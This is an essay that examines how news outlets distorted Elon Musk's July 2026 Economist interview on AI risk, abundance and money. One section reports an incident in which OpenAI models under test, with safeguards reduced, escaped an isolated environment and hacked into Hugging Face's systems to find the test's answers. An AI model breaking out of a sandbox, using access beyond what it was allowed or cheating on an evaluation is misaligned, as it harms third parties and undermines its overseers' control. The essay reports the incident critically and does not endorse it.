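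The difference matters even though Musk agreed. People accept an interviewer's wording for many reasons, such as keeping the conversation moving, and "pretty much" suggests that he accepted hers loosely. Quotation marks present that loose agreement as a slogan of his own. They also make the line more likely to spread unchecked, because a reporter who might look up the exact words behind a paraphrase will assume that somebody has already done so for a quotation.

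The article also goes beyond Musk's words when it says he concluded that there is no point trying to stop "or slow" AI. He said that he couldn't see a way to stop it. A few minutes later he recommended that companies give their rivals a week or two with each major new model before release, which would slow AI down a little.

The News International handled the same exchange better. Its headline quotes "enjoy the ride", Musk's exact words in the recording. Quiroz-Gutierrez avoided the problem by using no quotation marks. "Peer review" is the reporter's term for what Musk described as competitors reviewing a new model, and "should" correctly presents the idea as a recommendation.

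An accurate quotation can still leave out a hedge. NDTV's *Elon Musk Believes Humans Will Lose Control In A Decade* quotes the chimpanzee sentence almost exactly but starts just after "I think it is unlikely", which shows how sure Musk was.

The supposed English transcript on cnyes, the same one Sina carried, is far worse. In it, Musk states that AI "will exceed the combined intelligence of all humans" within roughly five years, without a "may" or any sign that he is guessing. When the interviewer asks about the rocket that might explode, he replies that others would keep advancing AI "even if we paused", but in the recording he turns to his own history with OpenAI. The invented reply is a familiar argument against a pause and sounds like something he might say, so a reader would have little reason to suspect it.

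## The 10 to 20% figure and "extinction by 2036"

The 10 to 20% figure that Minton Beddoes read back to Musk was almost two years old. Musk had given it at least twice before, for slightly different outcomes, and in July 2026 he neither repeated nor withdrew it. Several outlets still reported it as his current estimate. Six days after the interview came out, IBTimes UK, a British news site, published a headline that attributed to him a warning of extinction by 2036 and left out the percentage.

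### Riyadh and the White House

At the investment conference in Riyadh in October 2024, Musk said AI was "most likely going to be great". According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, he then put the chance "that it goes bad" at perhaps 10 to 20%. He gave no date and didn't explain what going bad would involve. He also called AI "a significant existential threat" there, so he was presumably including extinction, but a future in which machines control people without killing them would also count as bad.

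The outcome became more specific in March 2025, when Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, and his co-host Ben Ferguson interviewed Musk at the White House for their podcast, *Verdict*. Musk told them there would be billions of humanoid robots and goods and services would become nearly free. Cruz then asked whether Skynet, the AI that turns on people in the *Terminator* films, was real, and how real the prospect was of "killer robots annihilating humanity".

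The published versions of Musk's answer differ. The transcript site Singju Post, which dates the first broadcast to 17 March, has "Likely, maybe 10%" and, when Cruz asks about the time frame, "Actually 10 years". The complete episode followed on 22 March. The automatic transcript in Metacast's *Complete Interview-A Sit Down w Elon Musk at the WH* (2025) has "Likely? Maybe ten percent?" and "Fat ten years". Damian Reilly's Spectator article from the same week, *Elon Musk’s AI predictions should terrify us*, quoted Musk as saying "20 percent likely, maybe 10 percent… in five to ten years".

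Reilly's version is almost certainly right. People who think something is likely don't put it at 10%, and the sentence makes sense once the missing "20 percent" is restored at the start. "Fat ten" is a plausible mishearing of "five to ten". Musk also later said the glass was 80 to 90% full, which matches a risk of 10 to 20%, not a flat 10%.

Musk did once attach a period to the figure, which makes Minton Beddoes's rocket question fairer than it looks in the July recording alone. Her "10 to 20% in 10 years" used the far end of the range he had given Cruz, but counted from the date of her own interview. Five to ten years from March 2025 ends between March 2030 and March 2035, while ten years from the Economist interview ends in July 2036. That is a small liberty in a live conversation. A reporter could accurately have written that in 2025 Musk saw a 10 to 20% chance of killer robots annihilating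 humanity within ten years, provided the year was included.

The Cruz exchange also shows how rough the estimate was. Musk said 20%, then immediately lowered it to 10%. He then explained the glass by saying that "extreme prosperity for all" was 80% likely. If the other 20% is the chance of killer robots, no probability is left for outcomes in between, such as people surviving but being poorer, or AI disappointing. Musk can hardly think those outcomes are impossible. More likely, his 10 to 20% covered everything other than prosperity, as it had in Riyadh, and "killer robots" was Cruz's wording. Still, Musk answered the question as Cruz had asked it, so he can't reasonably object when people quote the number as his estimate, at the time, of the chance of extinction.

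Little suggests that Musk derived the figure from a forecast of when dangerous AI would arrive. In Riyadh he expected AI to be able to do anything a person can within a year or two, and to match all people combined about three years after that, in 2028 or 2029. Five months later he told Cruz that in ten years AI could "probably" do anything better than a human cognitively. Cruz had asked about ten years, so Musk may not have changed his mind. But the two forecasts sound very different, and he put the risk at 10 to 20% both times.

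Minton Beddoes told Musk that he had sounded worried when he gave the figure and now seemed relaxed. The podcast doesn't support this very well, since within two questions he was describing the glass as mostly full. A year before the Economist interview, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity* (Hetzner, 2025) reported that Musk thought AI would "most likely" be good for mankind and wanted to be there to see it even if it wasn't. That is close to "Let's enjoy the ride". His mood had changed a good deal since the 2023 letter, but much less since he spoke to Cruz.

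| Occasion | Who brought up the number | Outcome | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riyadh, October 2024 | Musk | AI "goes bad" | none |
| Cruz's podcast, March 2025 | Musk | "killer robots annihilating humanity" (Cruz's words) | five to ten years |
| The Economist, July 2026 | Minton Beddoes | killer robots wiping out humanity | ten years, in her third question |
| *The View*, September 2026 | Cruz | AI wiping out humanity | "5 to 10 years" |

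### Cruz tells the story again

The last row is a retelling by Cruz, who appeared on *The View*, an American daytime talk show, on 9 September 2026. About two days earlier, the news had broken that the AI researcher Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic and said that the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all by the end of the decade". According to Creepy Catalog's *Ted Cruz Went on ‘The View’ and Said Elon Musk Told Him*, the host Alyssa Farah Griffin used such warnings to press Cruz on what the Senate would do, and he answered with Musk's number.

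TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026) covered the appearance and placed the podcast "back in January", but it was from March 2025. Because the forecast covered ten years, anyone who took this to mean January 2026 would expect the period to end in January 2036, not March 2035. TMZ gave the whole range in its main headline, but only "20% Chance of Killing Us All" in a second headline directly underneath.

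In both transcripts of the podcast, Cruz responds to the killer robots with "So soon?", and "holy crap" appears in the greetings at the start. TMZ nevertheless reported "Holy crap!!!" as his reaction to the prediction, and Creepy Catalog also wrote that he had reacted that way in 2025.

Creepy Catalog also wrongly credits Musk with Cruz's remark that, if there are going to be killer robots, he would rather they were American than Chinese. Cruz was interviewing Musk in a different recording, but the mistake is the same one reporters made with the Economist interview, where they presented one of the interviewer's lines as Musk's view.

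Musk was still avoiding the question that month. At the All-In Summit, a technology conference that TRT Haber's *Elon Musk'tan yapay zeka tehdidine esprili yanıt* places in Los Angeles, someone asked him about AI ending humanity. Topçu (2026), in *Elon Musk'tan "yapay zeka" açıklaması*, quotes him in Turkish as saying that he didn't want to disappoint anyone, but we will all die one day anyway. He had given Minton Beddoes much the same answer in July, when he also mentioned the heat death of the universe.

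### How her question became his answer

The Indian news site NDTV wrote that Musk "maintains there's a 10 to 20% chance" that AI could wipe out humanity, and a summary point above the article says he warned of human extinction at the same odds. In the recording, the figure comes from the question, and Musk's answer about the size of the risk is "It's not zero". NDTV left out that answer but quoted the remark that immediately followed it, about looking on the bright side.

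They would also have had trouble finding the recording, because NDTV says only that Musk was speaking "in a podcast" and doesn't mention The Economist. The number did come from a podcast, but a different one, from the previous year.

Francis Fong, an IT expert who writes for The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, opened a column by saying that Musk "offered a stark assessment" of a 10 to 20% chance of robots annihilating humanity. Musk offered no such assessment in July. Fong correctly named the interviewer and the Tesla factory where she met Musk, which makes the claim look as though someone had checked it.

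The column attributes to Musk a probability he didn't state, and also a warning that "logical glitches or unaligned objective functions" could make robots dangerous. When Minton Beddoes asked him about killer robots, he didn't explain how they might come about. Fong then credits unnamed analysts with the idea that rival AI firms should review each other's work, although Musk proposed something similar in the interview.

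CEOInterviews.AI's machine-generated summary of the short clip, *Elon Musk on AI*, makes the same error about the number. It uses the word "maintained" and lists as a key takeaway that Musk "still sees" such a chance. The figure appears again under "Numbers and commitments", with a link to 1:53 in the clip. The site promises that every figure links to the moment when it was said, and this link does, but the speaker is Minton Beddoes, asking her question. Any checking the site does seems to cover the number and the time but not the speaker.

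The word "still" probably explains much of this error. Minton Beddoes asked Musk whether he had changed his view, and he began, "I still think there's risk." A person or program summarizing the exchange needs to say what he still thinks, and the only figure nearby is hers. Combining his words with her figure gives "Musk still thinks there is a 10 to 20% risk", which neither of them said.

NDTV, the machine summary and the first of two IBTimes UK articles all used the verb "maintain". There is no good evidence that they copied it from one another, though they might have. "Maintain" is a common newspaper verb. NDTV's quotations also include "my sort of philosophical conclusion" and "I sort of think", while CEOInterviews.AI's transcript leaves out both uses of "sort of", so NDTV must have taken its quotations from somewhere else. The verb is a poor choice here because it suggests that Musk stood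 by his estimate when challenged, but he responded to the challenge by talking about physics.

Writers in other languages also presented the figure as current. The Russian site АПН called it Musk's own forecast, and Chinese headlines, including 新浪网's *AI有20%的概率消灭人类！马斯克：别按停止键 享受这段旅程* (2026), gave only the upper end, 20%.

The 10 to 20% figure was easy to report accurately. In SmokingJoe's Free Republic post of the clip, *Elon Musk on AI*, Musk acknowledges a risk above zero, "which he previously estimated at 10-20%". The word "previously" marks this as an earlier estimate. Outlets could also report a reluctance to give a number, as Fortune (2026) did when it described a Google DeepMind executive named Ibrahim as cautious about putting an exact percentage on AI causing humanity's downfall, and equally sceptical of Musk's paradise without scarcity.

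### From a range to 20%

IBTimes UK published its first article on Monday 27 July, under a headline that Musk "Accepts 20% Chance of AI Annihilation". The page gives the figure in three forms: 20% in the headline and subheading, "up to 20%" in the caption under Musk's photograph, and "between 10% and 20%" in the first paragraph.

The possible outcome also changes, from "annihilation" in the headline to "extinction" in the subheading and "catastrophe" in the first paragraph. People can survive a catastrophe, so the first paragraph is milder than the headline. It is also more accurate, but either one would leave readers thinking that Musk had restated the figure in July.

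The headline keeps only the top of the range, which is double the 10% Musk moved towards when he spoke to Cruz. Other headlines did the same. Windows Central paired an undated report on another of his forecasts, that AI would be smarter than people by the end of 2026, with "a 20% chance it might end humanity". "Up to 20%" would have been nearly as short and would have made clear that the number is a maximum.

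The reporter, Clarizza Potoy, evidently knew that the estimate had a history. She noted that Musk likened AI to "summoning the demon" in 2014, and she mentioned an estimate of his from March 2025, the month of the Cruz podcast. She still wrote that he had "maintained" the figure in July. The subheading calls his position "a striking shift in his stance", which is hard to reconcile with what he had been saying since 2024.

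The first half of the headline, "Humans Won't Be in Charge in 10 Years", is in quotation marks, but Musk did not say those words. They are a fair paraphrase of his view, except that they omit his "unlikely".

### The headline of 29 July

Two days later, another IBTimes UK reporter, Bgie Areña, wrote *'No Way to Stop It'* (2026). The headline continues, "Elon Musk Warns Humans Will Lose Control of AI and Face Extinction by 2036", and no longer gives a percentage. Nearly all of its parts have some source, but Musk never combined them this way.

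| Words in the headline | Nearest source | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| "No Way to Stop It" | Musk: "I can't see any way to really stop this incredible momentum" | a paraphrase in quotation marks, with a new meaning for "it" |
| "Warns" | Musk: "look on the bright side" | the tone |
| "Humans Will Lose Control of AI" | Musk thought it "unlikely" that people would be in control | a probability became a certainty |
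| "Face Extinction" | the 10 to 20% in Minton Beddoes's questions | the number went, and so did the person who raised it |
| "by 2036" | Musk on abundance: "Let's see where we stand in 2036" | the date moved to the opposite outcome |

The quotation is probably the worst part, although it looks harmless. When Musk said he couldn't see a way to stop "it", he meant the momentum of AI and robots. Because the quotation comes first in this headline, "it" can only refer to the loss of human control and the extinction mentioned next. Readers will conclude that Musk thinks extinction can't be prevented. But he also talked about minimising the probability of the bad outcome, which would be pointless if that outcome were certain.

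The headline attaches 2036 to extinction, but in the short clip Musk mentions the year only once, immediately after predicting "an age of amazing abundance", as the date when people can check whether he was right. Minton Beddoes's ten years also lead to 2036. The outer limit Musk gave Cruz falls around then too, but only if the count restarts in 2026. The headline writer may have had any of these in mind.

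The rest of the page is milder than the headline. In its description for search engines and social media, IBTimes UK says AI "could" outstrip human intelligence within five years and "leave humanity powerless by 2036". This implies that people would still be alive, as do the subheading, in which they "no longer call the shots", and the article's other subject, their form of money. However, the article's first sentence changes the description's "could" to "will surpass". The phrase "AI extinction risk" appears only among the search engine keywords, which readers don't see. If the headline had also included the word "risk", much of this problem would have gone away.

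"Humanity powerless by 2036" is a reasonable summary of what Musk said, though a little too certain. So somebody at the site had understood that his prediction was about control, but the headline added extinction.

Losing control of AI can lead to extinction, and many people who worry about AI fear that machines no one controls will pursue goals incompatible with human survival. A headline writer who knows this argument might assume that extinction follows from loss of control. Musk expects only the loss of control, so a report of his views has to distinguish the two, even if the reporter thinks one would lead to the other.

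Musk's estimates for losing control and for extinction differ. He called it unlikely that people would be in control in ten years, which puts the chance of losing control above 50%. His old estimate of extinction was at most 20%. Suppose, in the headline's favor, that the old estimate still holds, that it covers the same ten years, and that extinction always counts as a loss of control. Then the chance that people lose control but survive is over 30%, and extinction accounts for less than two fifths of the futures in which people lose control. If he thinks a loss of control is 80% likely, which is closer to how he talks, extinction accounts for at most a quarter of them.

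### Odds of survival

On the same generous assumption, Musk thinks humanity will probably survive to 2036. Survival is nine times as likely as extinction if the chance of extinction by then is 10%, and four times as likely if it is 20%, the most pessimistic figure that anyone could attribute to him. The headline mentions only extinction, the less likely outcome, and leaves out the odds.

These odds are still horrifying. Nobody would let a child on a bus that had a one in ten chance of killing everyone aboard, and a newspaper would have good reason to lead with such a number. A headline like "Musk once put risk of AI wiping out humanity at up to 20%" would be accurate and frightening enough. But the odds don't justify a headline that reads as though he expects AI to wipe out humanity.

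Moving the forecast to 2036 without adjusting it also overstates the risk slightly. Musk's ten years began in March 2025, and 16 months had passed without killer robots by the time of the interview. If the risk were the same every year, the original 20% would have fallen to about 17.6% for the remaining period, and the original 10% to about 8.7%. The real adjustment would probably be smaller, because any danger from robots should grow as they become more numerous and capable. Nobody who reused the forecast seems to have considered how much to adjust it.

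Imagining that the date has arrived is a less clear test of a probability. If people are still alive in 2036, that wouldn't prove a 10 to 20% estimate wrong, because that estimate implied survival was more likely. But it would prove "extinction by 2036" wrong, and Musk would get the blame for a failed prediction he hadn't made.

### Could "face" mean only a risk?

The headline is easiest to defend if "face" means "be at risk of", as when a defendant faces ten years in prison but may be acquitted. Musk does think that people are at risk of extinction. The defence is stronger if "by 2036" refers to when people will be at risk rather than when they will die. The headline would then mean that within ten years people will have lost control of AI and will no longer decide whether they survive. Musk might well agree with that.

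This reading is grammatical and fits the description's "powerless by 2036" better than the other one. Areña, or whoever wrote the headline, may honestly have meant it that way.

That is an unnatural way to read the words, though. When a deadline follows "face", it usually applies to the event itself. If a report says that a shop faces closure by Friday, people expect it to close by Friday, not to become at risk of closing by then. The quotation in front makes the weaker reading even less natural, because it is odd to say that there is no way to stop a mere exposure to risk. The date also means almost nothing on that reading. Musk said in July that the risk was already "not zero", so people face extinction in that sense today.

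The defence therefore shows that the headline is not false on every reading, but the headline is still misleading. It distorts all four of the points that concern the claim itself, by changing how sure Musk was, what he was predicting and by when, and by making him the source of a danger that his interviewer had raised. The 27 July headline is a milder case. It exaggerates an estimate that he had given and presents it as current, but it does make clear that extinction is the less likely outcome.

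Neither IBTimes UK article carried a correction on the day it appeared. Each page gives the same time for publication and last modification, which is 15:29 on 27 July for the first article and 12:41 on 29 July for the second. The matching times don't rule out a later change. But the site had published Musk's range in the opening paragraph of the first article, two days before the second went online.

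## The OpenAI incident that was attached to the interview

Several outlets put Musk's line "Let's enjoy the ride" next to news that broke after he said it. He and Minton Beddoes recorded the interview on 20 July. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models had broken into another AI company's systems during a test, and The Economist published the interview on 23 July. Musk could not have been responding to the announcement, but readers might easily think he was.

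### When Musk was speaking

The Economist's written article doesn't give the date of the interview. The best evidence is Quiroz-Gutierrez's report in Fortune that it was recorded on Monday, before OpenAI disclosed the breach. Basenor, a blog, gives the full date as Monday 20 July, but it would be weak evidence by itself because it relies on a single post on X.

The News International also supports 20 July, since it puts the recording one day before OpenAI's announcement. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) dates that announcement to the Tuesday, 21 July. The News International's report went online more than an hour before the X post that Basenor used, so it must have got its information elsewhere, probably from the BBC. At least two lines of reporting therefore give 20 July, although both may be based on something The Economist told reporters.

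The conversation also fits that date. In The Economist's full interview, Minton Beddoes says that Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a new AI regulator "just last week", and that the Chinese model Kimi K3 came out last week too. Those remarks would fit any day in the week of the interview, but a better clue is that neither she nor Musk mentions OpenAI's admission that its models broke into another firm. She asks about the cybersecurity risks of one of Anthropic's models, and he explains why he dislikes OpenAI's Sam Altman. If either had known about the admission, one of them would surely have mentioned it.

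Part of the story was already public by then. In its statement of Tuesday 21 July, OpenAI (2026) noted that Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in the week before and blamed an AI agent. The statement revealed that the agent ran on OpenAI's models. Musk therefore spoke after the break-in but before OpenAI told the public that its models were behind it.

| July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Week of 13 July | Hugging Face discloses that an AI agent broke into its systems |
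| Monday 20 July | Minton Beddoes interviews Musk in Texas |
| Tuesday 21 July | OpenAI says its models were responsible |
| Wednesday 22 July | Musk posts "We are in the Singularity" on X |
| Thursday 23 July | The Economist publishes the interview |
| Monday 27 July | Hugging Face publishes a detailed account |
| 28 and 29 July | OpenAI adds to its statement |

### What happened at Hugging Face

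OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had reduced the safeguards that normally make them refuse such work. The models got out of a test environment that was supposed to be isolated, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test's answers. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's latest public model, and a more capable unreleased model.

Hugging Face, the victim, backed the main points. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, called the incident "possibly the first of its kind" and praised OpenAI's help in investigating it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face then published a 23-page report, with contributions from OpenAI, which a reporter for Fortune (2026) compared to a strange science fiction novel.

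OpenAI's later updates made the incident look slightly wider, because the models had used a small number of accounts on other services, four of them during the Hugging Face break-in. The updates also made it look less like a failed product launch, because the unreleased model was a research prototype that OpenAI said it had never meant to release. The company had so far found nothing else as serious, and it asked two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how the models had behaved.

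According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a post on a personal blog, Hugging Face corrected the length of the intrusion and its description of the datasets involved. On 30 July it also corrected its statements about third parties and softened a passage about the test's answer key. None of these changes casts doubt on whether the break-in happened.

Critics mostly argued about what the incident meant. Wilkins (2026), in *Suspicion Grows About OpenAI's Tale About Its Rogue Hacker AI*, accused the company of using scare tactics. He quoted John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, who thinks OpenAI has a habit of announcing how dangerous its AI is to show investors how powerful it is. OpenAI was preparing to go public at the time. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026), added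 the objection that people at OpenAI had chosen to turn off some safeguards, so the result should not have been very surprising.

Those are good reasons to read OpenAI's adjectives with care, but weaker reasons to doubt the events. Hugging Face also drew a convenient lesson from the break-in. Delangue said that AI safety would be solved "in the open", which is how his company does business. But Hugging Face had detected the intruder and begun containing it before the two companies' teams were in contact.

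### What "escaped" suggests

The headline on the ABC News page describes the models as breaking free from human control. Even Futurism, which published Wilkins's sceptical article, described them as "busting out of the lab" in its summary for search engines. Such phrases suggest an escaped animal that is still at large.

OpenAI's statement instead describes software in a test reaching computers that it was not supposed to reach. Nothing in the statement suggests that a model copied itself to another place and kept running there. Such access is serious even when the model itself stays where it was. Afterwards, OpenAI deactivated the unreleased model, encrypted it and restricted access to it, which it could hardly have done if the model had escaped.

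The word "control" causes a similar problem. OpenAI did lose control of its test in the everyday sense, since its models attacked a company that had not agreed to take part. But Musk and Minton Beddoes were discussing a loss of control over the whole world, and at Hugging Face, people and their software noticed the intrusion and stopped it. The incident may be an early sign of the future Musk expects, but using the same word for both is not evidence that it is.

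Webull, a trading platform with its own news pages, used a better phrase when it wrote that an AI agent "escaped a secure testing environment". The wording makes clear what the agent escaped from and doesn't suggest that it is still loose.

### The reports that joined the two

The News International built its story around the timing. In its headline, Musk says "enjoy the ride" on AI "hours before control crisis". The first sentence explains that the interview was recorded the day before OpenAI's announcement, so readers know from the start that Musk was unaware of it when he spoke. The headline is also defensible if "says" refers to the day of the recording.

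The subheading contradicts this by placing the interview's release, rather than its recording, hours before the announcement, and the article repeats the error further down. The interview was actually released two days after the announcement. The article therefore has the interview coming out before an event that was already in the news, so a reader who notices the conflict can't tell which sentence to believe.

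The News International also says that the timing "undermined Musk's dismissal of AI safety concerns", although two paragraphs earlier it reports that he was still worried about the risks. The incident did little to undermine what he had said. He thinks it unlikely that people will be in charge in ten years, and an AI getting out of a test environment, if anything, supports that view. It counts more against his hope that AI will have good values, but models cheating on a test is only weak evidence of how a far more capable AI would treat humanity.

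The article also changes the question that prompted Musk's remark about all roads leading to the acceleration of AI. Minton Beddoes had asked him about the exploding rocket, and he was talking about his own part in speeding up the industry. The article says she had pressed him on competition from OpenAI and Anthropic. Webull also attributes the remark to competition from those two companies, so the two reports may share a source. Adding OpenAI to the question makes the move to OpenAI's incident in the next paragraph look more natural than it should.

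*Elon Musk urges public to 'enjoy the ride' with AI*, published by the email provider GMX, correctly places the interview a day before OpenAI's announcement, which it says raised alarms about AI acting outside its intended limits. But its next sentence begins "Musk acknowledged such concerns", so he appears to be answering criticism that nobody had yet made. He had acknowledged a risk from AI in general. The article also says he wanted the public to take "a measured perspective", but his actual advice, to look on the bright side, isn't especially measured.

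Even a careful report can confuse the order of events. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that Musk's comments "come after" OpenAI's announcement, then explains in the next paragraph that he made them before it, though they were published afterward. Reporters commonly date a remark from the day it becomes public, which works well for a speech or a press release but badly for an interview that an editor holds for three days while other news breaks.

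Webull goes from "enjoy the ride" to "Earlier this week, OpenAI reported a security breach". A subheading between them helps by marking the change of subject. But the passage doesn't say when Musk spoke, and readers will assume that a new interview came after something that happened earlier in the week.

Basenor, the Tesla accessories blog, explains the timing best of these reports. It says that Musk formed his views without knowing what OpenAI would reveal, and that his positions "may read differently now than they did in the room". Readers can then compare the two events without assuming that Musk had compared them himself.

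The British site UNILAD reportedly also paired his remarks with the incident, but a search did not find the article, so its headline and date are unconfirmed. АПН in Russia and a post on the Chinese portal Sina did the same.

### How a wrong date changes the story

Huxiu's article of 27 July and the Chinese text on cnyes wrongly date the conversation to 23 July, the day the video was published. The mistake is easy to make because the video gives only its publication date. Gizmodo avoided it by calling the video a taped interview that "went live Thursday".

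The three-day error in the interview's date matters because OpenAI's announcement came within those three days, so the wrong date puts Musk's remarks on the wrong side of the announcement. The error makes no difference to most of what he said, such as his guess about 2031.

If Musk really had spoken on 23 July, his remark that he saw no way to stop the momentum of AI would sound like indifference to a break-in that had been in the news for two days. His failure to mention OpenAI's models would look like evasion, or perhaps tact towards Altman. Minton Beddoes would also look bad for asking three times about killer robots without raising the week's biggest AI story. The wrong date is enough to create these impressions, even if every quotation is accurate.

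The slip does no such harm in Huxiu's own article, which doesn't mention the incident. But another writer could take the date from Huxiu and the incident from somewhere else, and reverse the order of events without noticing, because each fact had a source. None of the reports here clearly made that mistake, but both the date and the incident were available within a week.

### What Musk said afterwards

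Reporters who wanted Musk's reaction could quote his post "We are in the Singularity", which came the day after OpenAI's announcement. Quiroz-Gutierrez points out that Musk was replying to somebody else's summary of several recent advances in AI, including the attack on Hugging Face.

That makes the post the closest thing in this coverage to a comment on the incident, but Musk didn't name OpenAI or Hugging Face, or say whether he found the news exciting or alarming. He may have been reacting to the whole list or to another item on it. He did write the post after the announcement and in answer to a text that mentioned the attack, and neither is true of "Let's enjoy the ride". A report could fairly have said that he responded to a list of AI news, including the break-in, by declaring that the singularity had arrived.

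Another passage in the interview is far more relevant to the incident than the one most outlets chose. From 22:32 in The Economist's full interview, Minton Beddoes and Musk discuss Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking ability had worried the American government. Officials had used the threat of export controls to prevent its wide release. Musk said that they should have that power, but that Amazon, not someone in government, had spotted the danger and called the White House. His view of what should happen when an AI model turns out to be good at breaking into computers would have told readers more about how he might see OpenAI's test than his remark about enjoying the ride.

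### Whether the pairing was fair

An article could reasonably mention both events. Musk runs an AI company, he had just said that he couldn't control an AI much smarter than himself, and in the same week a rival's models did something their makers had not intended. Other outlets supplied context that was missing from The Economist's written article, which discusses the "imminent risks" of powerful AI and Musk's ideas for testing new models but doesn't mention the incident. The Economist had two days to add it.

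A reporter could use the incident to test Musk's proposals without pretending that he had it in mind. Review by competitors before release would not have caught the research prototype, which misbehaved in an internal test and was never going to be released. His other suggestion, a regular call between the leading companies about safety and security, might have done more good.

The objection is that readers treat neighbouring sentences as connected. When an article quotes Musk saying "enjoy the ride" and describes a break-in in the next paragraph, readers infer that he was talking about the break-in. His optimistic remark about the long run then sounds callous. Readers can come away with a false belief about what Musk knew even if every quotation is accurate.

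On balance, it was fair to report the interview and the OpenAI incident together, but some of the wording that linked them was misleading. Basenor makes the connection honestly, as does the opening of The News International's article. The phrases "undermined", "such concerns" and "come after" present two events in the same week as a challenge and a reply. Giving the recording date once, near the top, helps a good deal, but every later sentence has to be consistent with it.

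## Money, Bitcoin and a prediction about 2036

In The Economist's full interview, Musk made his prediction about money in reply to questions about profits. Minton Beddoes asked him how his companies would make money in ten years, and he described an economy full of robots. She pointed out that people buy his shares because they expect him to make money, and asked if he would sell the robots. "I'll make another prediction," Musk said. "Money won't matter in 2036."

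She doubted that his shareholders thought so. Musk asked what anyone wants money for, and listed food, housing, transport and entertainment. If robots and AI provide more of these than any human could consume, he said, "what do you need money for in that case?" Half a minute later he conceded, "I guess between now and then you'll need money, sure," but he never explained how his companies would earn it.

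The concession covers the next ten years, the period most of his shareholders care about. His own company still measures value in dollars. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the amended registration document for its share sale, shows that the company granted Musk a billion shares in January 2026. He keeps them only if SpaceX founds a permanent colony on Mars and its market value passes a series of targets, the highest of which is $7.5 trillion. Musk also told Minton Beddoes that he expects to pay "many trillions in tax", just before he said that taxes would become somewhat irrelevant too.

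### Why he expects prices to fall

Half an hour later, Minton Beddoes asked what people without jobs would live off. Musk said at 35:35 that the Treasury should simply send them cheques. She objected that this would cause inflation. Musk replied that inflation is the ratio of money to goods and services, so prices fall if output grows faster than the money supply. He predicted that "deflation will be the issue, not inflation".

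This is textbook economics. Economists write it as M × V = P × Q, where M is the amount of money, V is how often each unit changes hands in a year, P is the average price and Q is the quantity of goods and services sold. Suppose the money supply grows by 50%, to 1.5 times its original size, and output grows by 200%, to three times its original size. If money changes hands at the same rate as before, the average price falls to 1.5 ÷ 3, or half of what it was.

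That last condition may not hold. If each dollar changed hands twice as often, prices wouldn't fall at all. If people put off spending because they expected lower prices next year, prices would fall by more than half. The example also uses one average price for everything. Robots might make chairs almost free, but they can't make more land in central London, so the average price could halve while rents there went up.

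Tripling output in ten years would take growth of about 11.6% a year, several times the world economy's usual rate. Musk used a larger example, an increase of a thousand percent, which would multiply output by eleven and require growth of about 27% a year to happen by 2036.

Even if he is right about all this, cheaper goods don't make money pointless. In the example, a $10 meal would cost $5, and a person with no income still couldn't buy it. Musk's own answer to that problem is the cheques, which are money. Money would stop mattering only if most things people want were free or too cheap to be worth charging for. The arithmetic in his deflation argument is sound, but it supports a much smaller claim than the one about 2036.

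The two predictions are also hard to reconcile if they describe the same year. Deflation hurts people who owe money, because their debts stay the same while prices and often wages fall, but that wouldn't be a problem if money didn't matter. Musk probably meant that prices will fall before money stops mattering, which fits his remark that people will need money until then.

### A ready-made headline

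The prediction was five words long and included a date, so headline writers could use it almost unchanged. Kanchwala's *Money Won't Matter In 2036* appeared on 28 July in the Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper. *"Money won't matter in 2036" Elon Musk predicts* (Ramesh, 2026) appeared in The American Bazaar, an American news site. El Economista in Argentina had already announced the end of money and work.

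The quotation is accurate in both, and Musk did say it without a hedge. Kanchwala added hedges, writing in her first sentence that money "may" stop mattering by 2036 and in the subheading that AI and robotics "could" make it irrelevant. She also quoted the "if" in Musk's reasoning, the proposal for cheques, the argument about deflation and Minton Beddoes's worries about jobs, inequality and political backlash.

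But she left out the shareholders and Musk's concession that people will need money until then. Without the question about profits, readers can't tell that he had just avoided explaining where his companies' income would come from. Kanchwala also wrote that Musk thought conventional economic assumptions might not hold in an AI economy. He did say that things like inflation would not be relevant in the future, but he then relied on a very conventional account of what causes inflation.

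Ramesh left out the same two passages and changed more. She attributed the remarks to "a recent podcast appearance" and didn't name The Economist. She also wrote that AI would overtake collective human intelligence within ten years. Musk had guessed about five, so hers is a rare report that made him sound more cautious than he was.

Her opening sentence matters more, because she wrote there that Musk believes "physical currency and traditional financial systems" will cease to matter. Musk had simply said "money". Ramesh's readers could reasonably conclude that some untraditional, digital money will survive, with Bitcoin the obvious candidate. She didn't draw that conclusion herself, and noted near the end that Musk hadn't specified what might replace money.

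Lichtenberg (2026), in Fortune's *Elon Musk’s vision of a post-money future got mocked*, described the jokes online and the reply of Vinod Khosla, a Silicon Valley investor. Khosla said he would "modify" the prediction, so that money won't matter in 2036 "only if the politics permits this great abundance". In a 2024 essay, he had warned that AI might enrich a small elite and leave everyone else insecure unless governments redistribute the gains. Musk's argument needs something like this condition, because he infers what people can have from how much robots can produce and says little about who owns the robots. Minton Beddoes had raised the same problem in the interview.

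Lichtenberg explained the reasoning well but also omitted the shareholders and the concession. Musk said "if" robots produce more than people can consume, but Lichtenberg wrote "once" they do. None of the three reports mentioned Musk's proviso about a third world war.

Fortune had already run a very similar headline seven months earlier, on Royle's *Bad luck, six-figure earners* (2025), in which Musk warned that money would "disappear". The caption under his photograph said that salaries and savings could be irrelevant "within a few decades", but in July he gave reporters a specific year.

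### How Bitcoin got into the story

IBTimes UK did not mention Bitcoin in the description or keywords of its first article on the interview, published on 27 July. Two days later, it mentioned Bitcoin in the description of its article with the headline about extinction by 2036, writing that Musk's AI prediction "throws his growing commitment to Bitcoin into sharper relief". In the subheading, it wrote that Musk is making a "quiet bet" that once people are no longer in charge, Bitcoin could be the only money left that works without them.

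Neither line mentions a purchase, an amount or a remark by Musk, who didn't bring up Bitcoin in the interview. The lines also fit badly with the headline above them, because money would be useless if humans were extinct.

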